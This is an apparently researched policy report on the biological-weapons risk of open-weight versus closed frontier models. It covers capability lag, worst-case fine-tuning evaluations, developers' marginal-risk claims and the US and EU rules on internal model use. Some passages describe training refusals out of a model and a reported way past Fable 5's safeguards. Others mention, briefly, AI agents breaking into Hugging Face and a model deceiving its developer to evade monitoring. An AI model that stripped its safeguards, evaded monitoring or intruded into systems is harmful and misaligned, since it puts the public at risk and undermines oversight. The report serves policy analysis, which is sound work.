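An attacker might prefer a weaker open-weight model for privacy. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic discovered its five biology cases partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. If the same scientists had used an open-weight model on their own hardware, the model's developer would probably never have known.

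### How long the lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of general capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap is 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap between open and closed models has widened slightly since October 2025.

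Epoch's figure understates the lead of an unreleased model because it compares models that are already public. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an equally good open-weight model appears four months after the release. For those seven months, the company's staff will have had a better model than any available for download. For a model that may never be released, such as Anthropic's Model 2, public data can't show how long the lead will last.

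The lead matters more for some dangers than for others. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic thought might significantly help novices, came out in May 2025. With a lag of four to seven months, an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared by the end of that year. Guarding a helpful-only copy of Opus 4 therefore probably achieves little now. Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers, came out in June 2026. With the same lag, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between October 2026 and January 2027.

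A delay of a few months gives developers and governments time to find out what a new model can do before everyone has one like it, and each new frontier model starts another delay. These delays won't stop a state weapons programme that can wait.

### Is the lag the same in biology?

The four-month figure is an average across many subjects, and the lag varies a lot between them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of a six-to-seven-month lag in hacking, and a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The newsletter Interconnects warns that the choice of tests greatly affects the measured gap.

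There is much less evidence on biology. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, but it compared just one open-weight model with two closed ones.

The lag in biology could be longer than average if developers of open-weight models filter dangerous material out of their training data, since that safeguard remains after a model is downloaded. The lag could be shorter if they train on closed models' answers, since this distillation may pass on dangerous biology skills.

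The lag between open-weight and closed models is also hard to measure, because refusals lower the closed models' scores and make open-weight models look closer than they are. A fair comparison needs helpful-only versions of the closed models, which outsiders rarely get.

Question sets may no longer show much of a gap. In tests for Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on the text-only part of SecureBio's virology test. The latest models scored in the same range in May, though on a different version of the test. Similar scores don't mean that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos 5 at the long, original work that worries Anthropic most.

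### OpenAI's worst-case test

To estimate the marginal risk of an open-weight model, a developer has to test the version an attacker would use. Developers of earlier open-weight models typically reported how often the models refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates don't show what a model can do once someone has altered it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested an altered version, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

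The researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as that attacker might. They taught it to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero, and to perform as well as possible in biology with the help of a web browser. They made another version for hacking.

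The altered version beat human experts on one set of long-answer biology questions, on which the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. But the altered version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI compared the altered model with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its High level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. The two did about equally well on SecureBio's tests.

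The altered gpt-oss model was generally slightly more capable than the leading open-weight models of the time. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests than a DeepSeek model with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what an attacker could do with the rival models, because they didn't give those models the same extra training. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

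OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI released gpt-oss after also finding that, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near its level.

OpenAI had checked the model against a fixed level of danger as well as against rival models. If the altered version had reached that level, called High, OpenAI would have had a reason not to release the model even if a rival had already published an equally capable one.

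### The Beam determination

Reflection AI relied much more on comparison with rivals when it assessed Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. Under the company's safety framework, a model's risk is "Limited" if the model doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Reflection AI therefore ran the same biology tests on Beam and twelve other models.

Beam came first on questions about human pathogens, scoring 61% compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts, though the top five models were within about a point of each other. It tied for third in virology and came eighth in molecular biology and eleventh on two tasks that involved designing DNA fragments. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did clearly better than Beam on several tests and about as well on others.

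Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and they had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored the plans.

The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

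Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The trial can't establish this because every participant had a model, so it doesn't show how they would have done with only the internet. The many zeros suggest that most people without training make no progress in an afternoon, which fits the lack of significant uplift in Active Site's laboratory trial. But the person who scored 56 is more relevant to the risk than the 17 who scored zero, since an attack may need only one capable person.

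Refusals may also have affected the comparison. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous questions in SecureBio's refusal test. Only one other model refused more, and most of the others refused 35.9% or fewer. If refusals held back some of Beam's users, an attacker could get more out of the model by altering it. Reflection's account of its biology tests doesn't mention a version trained to comply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider such a version.

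Reflection called Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". It acknowledged that the trial was small, covered one pathogen and was only one piece of evidence. Beam plausibly adds little to that capability when Kimi K3 is already available, but this doesn't show that either model is safe.

### When every developer compares itself with the others

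When developers compare each new model with existing ones, the total risk can rise even though every developer reports no material increase. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because other open-weight models were nearly as capable. A year later, gpt-oss was one of the twelve models in Reflection's baseline, and the next developer can add Beam to its own baseline.

Suppose developers consider a capability increase immaterial if it is no more than 5% over the best existing model. If ten developers release models in turn, each 5% more capable than the last, the final model will be about 63% more capable than the one they started from (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). These numbers are invented, but small increases would compound in the same way whatever the percentage.

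Models that are no better than their rivals can cause a similar problem. If ten equally dangerous models are available, withdrawing one makes almost no difference, so each developer can truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk, even though all ten together may add a great deal.

The downloadable models that serve as the baseline are also poorly tested. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation standards they propose, and most met none. A developer may therefore be comparing its model with others whose worst-case abilities nobody has carefully examined.

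Marginal risk still matters when a company is deciding on a single release. Withholding Beam wouldn't remove Kimi K3 from anyone's computer, and open-weight models have benefits. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on closed ones misclassified its work as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that a US federal report concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended preparing to act as capabilities grew.

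A fixed baseline would stop the standard from slipping. Anthropic's weapons thresholds already use the best AI of 2023 as their baseline. A 2025 forum essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, also compares the risk with a fixed scenario, where no open-weight model can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons and closed models have good safeguards. It estimates that releasing open-weight models that can give such help would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.

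That estimate is very rough. The essay puts COVID-19's death toll at around 30 million and the added chance of a similar pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". A 0.1% chance would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.3%, or additional deaths from other causes. The essay still argues that the benefits of releasing these models probably outweigh the deaths, because outside researchers could use them to help prevent AI systems from escaping human control. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models, and that smaller, less dangerous ones would provide most of the benefit.

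People can disagree about that trade-off and still use the fixed baseline, which makes the deaths part of the decision. With a moving baseline, the deaths could stop counting as soon as one developer released a dangerous enough model.

The same problem could affect internal models. A company might relax its controls on a helpful-only version on the grounds that open-weight models have caught up. That would be reasonable if careful tests in biology showed they had, but a general lag of four months isn't enough to show that, and neither is a rival's claim about a model the public can't download.

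As open-weight models improve, more of the protection has to come from measures that work whichever model an attacker uses. Guerra's team recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early, tracing attacks to whoever carried them out, and limiting access to dangerous information. She thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but wouldn't by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme. The forum essay suggests that much better DNA screening and customer checks could remove most of the risk from amateurs, but not once AI can substantially help with advanced weapons research.

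## What does the law require before a model is released?

Neither American nor EU law requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a frontier model. The law mostly requires companies to assess and document severe risks, and many of the documents are due only when a company offers the model to others. A helpful-only version that never leaves the company falls under fewer rules. Newer US state laws partly cover it, but they let the company decide who may use it and what those users may ask.

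### When California's duties begin

The first of these state laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The operation count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a helpful-only version made by lightly retraining a frontier model should also count as a frontier model.

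SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk", which includes the risk that a model will give expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident. The definition covers risks from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it. The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore can't dismiss a dangerous answer just because a rival's open-weight model would give the same one.

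The main public document is a transparency report, in which a large developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and says how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer can publish the report as late as the day it deploys the model. The law sets no waiting period and does not require a state official's approval.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 AI laws and proposals in the US and the EU and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than a public or commercial release. California's later law, SB 53, defines it more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving access to red-teamers and human-feedback contractors would normally fall under this exception. On a plain reading, a company could let 50,000 contractors talk to an unfinished model without having to publish a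 transparency report.

### California's rules on internal use

Other duties in SB 53 apply before release. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it keeps outsiders and its own staff from copying unreleased weights.

The company writes this framework itself, so a vague one might still meet the requirement, but the company has to follow whatever it publishes. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and the biggest developers earn far more.

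The developer also has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The public can't get them through a records request.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of a helpful-only model on that basis alone if nobody had yet been hurt. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap doesn't seem to qualify either, because the company found no harm. By contrast, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify before anyone is hurt, if it does so outside a test and in a way that shows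 a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Whistleblowers could fill some of that gap. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

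The new whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a biosecurity testing team should qualify, but a product engineer who noticed a colleague's suspicious questions might not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking. Contractors employed by outside vendors probably don't get the new protections, although they may be the first to see a problem on the platforms they use.

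### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which the legislature passed the following March, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, uses the same definition of "deploy" and the same narrow list of critical safety incidents as California's law.

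New York gives its regulator somewhat more control. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, while in California it only has to give notice. New York's regulator may also pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's law explicitly allows this for incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but doesn't mention the summaries. Repeat violations in New York can cost up to $3 million each.

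New York also bars large developers from even developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is the only duty in these laws that resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's name, offices, main owners and contact people. It does not cover what the model can do.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it keeps the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws but adds mandatory outside audits and stronger rules on internal whistleblowing. The table compares the three laws. Its information on Illinois comes from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*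 (2026), and its information on what New York left out comes from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Who receives internal-use risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
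| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois audit is the biggest addition, because the other two states rely mostly on what a company reports about itself. But DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law on frameworks. Compliance doesn't establish that the framework is good enough or that the model is safe.

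An audit might still have caught something like the classifier gap, because an outside auditor could have compared the company's promises with its systems. But the auditor would have had to think to check the contractors' platforms.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models apply once they place a model on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point.

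According to the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a product and sells that product. Purely internal use shouldn't count as long as it isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A helpful-only model used only to measure dangerous capabilities would normally be exempt. It is less clear whether an unreleased model is exempt if staff use it to write much of the code for a commercial product.

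A provider's duty to notify the European Commission can begin during training. Notice is due within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, or of the provider learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", so its provider also has to evaluate it, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

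Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they are meeting these duties, and its safety chapter covers more of the period before release. Companies that sign it agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and to protect unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders. They also agree to write a report on the model's risks for the Commission's AI Office before placing the model on the market.

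Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that the code, like the California and New York laws, requires companies to plan for and report on the risks of internal use. But the code supplements an Act that focuses on models offered on the EU market. The Commission would have a weaker case for requiring a report on a model that a company never intends to offer there, as may be true of Anthropic's Model 2.

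### Testing by agreement

Governments examine some models before release, but only because the developers let them. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks, focusing on hacking, biology and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation and has no legal power to demand a model.

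Anthropic says that before it launched Claude Fable 5, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards. But these tests assess what the public will be able to do with the finished product. Employees may have been using the model for weeks by then, and the testers don't normally check who had access or what they asked it.

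An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary route. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but the firm expects companies that don't take part to face informal pressure.

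The NSA's tests measure skill at hacking. A model that is unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking might never become a covered model, so the older agreements matter more for pathogens.

Companies made two further promises in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, the news agency ANI reported. At the end of the month, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described the accord as a way for the firms to police themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court.

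Embedded evaluators could be the more useful of the two against internal misuse, because they would be present while staff used a model. That depends on what the companies let them see. An evaluator who can read test results but not employees' conversations would have little chance of spotting someone using a helpful-only version to plan an attack. A company can also withdraw a voluntary invitation, most easily when an evaluator finds something embarrassing.

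### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, and that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

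The disclaimer in the earlier order didn't prevent the directive, because it limited only that order's section on frontier models. The government appears to have used a different power. It didn't publish the directive, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs an export licence for activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction.

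The department had often sent such letters to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China. According to Just Security, it had never used them this broadly, against every foreign national.

Export controls can apply within a company because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if both people are in the same San Francisco office. That made the directive one of the few legal measures to bar particular employees from using a frontier model. But it sorted people by citizenship, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous, so it would have barred a Canadian safety researcher but not an American with bad intentions.

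The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to such methods, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, but the government didn't publish its own evidence.

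The suspension lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, including for access by foreigners within the US, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and that access began to return the next day. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW.

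Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is set out in law, transparent, and based on technical facts. As far as outsiders could tell, the June order was neither transparent nor based on technical facts. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be limited to private, one-off orders. Such orders are fast, which would matter in an emergency. But if other developers don't know what the problem was, they can't easily avoid repeating it.

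### Laws against the misuse itself

Making a biological weapon is already illegal almost everywhere, with or without AI. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its member states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, and requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. In the United States, developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or attempting or conspiring to do so, is punishable by up to life in prison. Teaching someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, intending them to use it for a violent crime, is also a federal crime. Britain's Biological Weapons Act of 1974 makes it an offence to develop or produce a biological weapon.

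These laws concern weapons and people's intentions, so they don't determine who may use a model. An employee who asked a helpful-only version how to make a pathogen, and did nothing else, might have broken only the company's rules. If the employee meant to use the answer, a prosecutor would have to prove that intent, even though someone testing the model's capabilities could have asked the same question. A company that carelessly gave the employee access would usually lack the criminal intent these laws require.

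The convention also lacks an inspectorate to check whether governments comply. A government that used an unguarded model for weapons work would violate the treaty, but other countries might not find out for years, as happened with the Soviet programme.

The law on dangerous pathogens shows what rules on access could look like. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, the US has required the FBI to check people before they can work with the most dangerous agents and toxins, and laboratories have to register and keep records. Stix and colleagues looked at how regulators handle biological agents, new chemicals and other hazards, and found that the rules often limit internal access and use. They recommend that AI companies set tiers of access to their most advanced internal systems according to need, possibly with security clearances.

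The comparison has limits, since a model, unlike a vial of anthrax, is not dangerous in itself. Employees mostly use internal models for ordinary coding, and checking tens of thousands of people as thoroughly as anthrax researchers are checked would be slow and expensive. Such checks would be much more reasonable for the few dozen people who need a helpful-only version with strong biology skills.

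### A proposal for reports on internal use

The state laws require developers to summarise the risks of internal use but barely specify what a good summary contains. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common standard that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's code. Whenever a developer started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would have to write a report arguing that this use was safe.

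A model could enter internal use and reach the public between two quarterly summaries. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. Linking the report to the model would fix this.

The proposed reports would also include indicators of insider threats, which companies would mainly send to regulators in confidence. For a helpful-only model, useful indicators might be the number of people with access, the share of their conversations that the company logs, and how often someone asked about weapons outside an assigned test. Having to report the number of people with access would have made it harder for Anthropic to overlook 50,000 contractors in its February assessment.

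Confidentiality is sensible, since a public list of unmonitored systems would help a spy or a disgruntled employee. But it means the public has to trust a state office to understand the figures and act on them. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and SB 53 doesn't give it the power to order a company to withdraw a model. Regulators would also become targets, because they would hold details of the weak points at several developers. A public version that gave only broad ranges, such as whether dozens or thousands of people can use a model without filters, would let outsiders compare companies without revealing much to an attacker.

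The work of reporting is a weaker objection for the largest companies, but it still has some force. The people who write these reports often also test the models, so a long report could delay safety work, and frequent new versions would add more paperwork. A developer could reduce this work by writing one report for a family of models and updating it when access or capabilities changed. The most important figures, such as how many people can use the helpful-only model, should be easy to produce because a company already needs them to keep the model secure.
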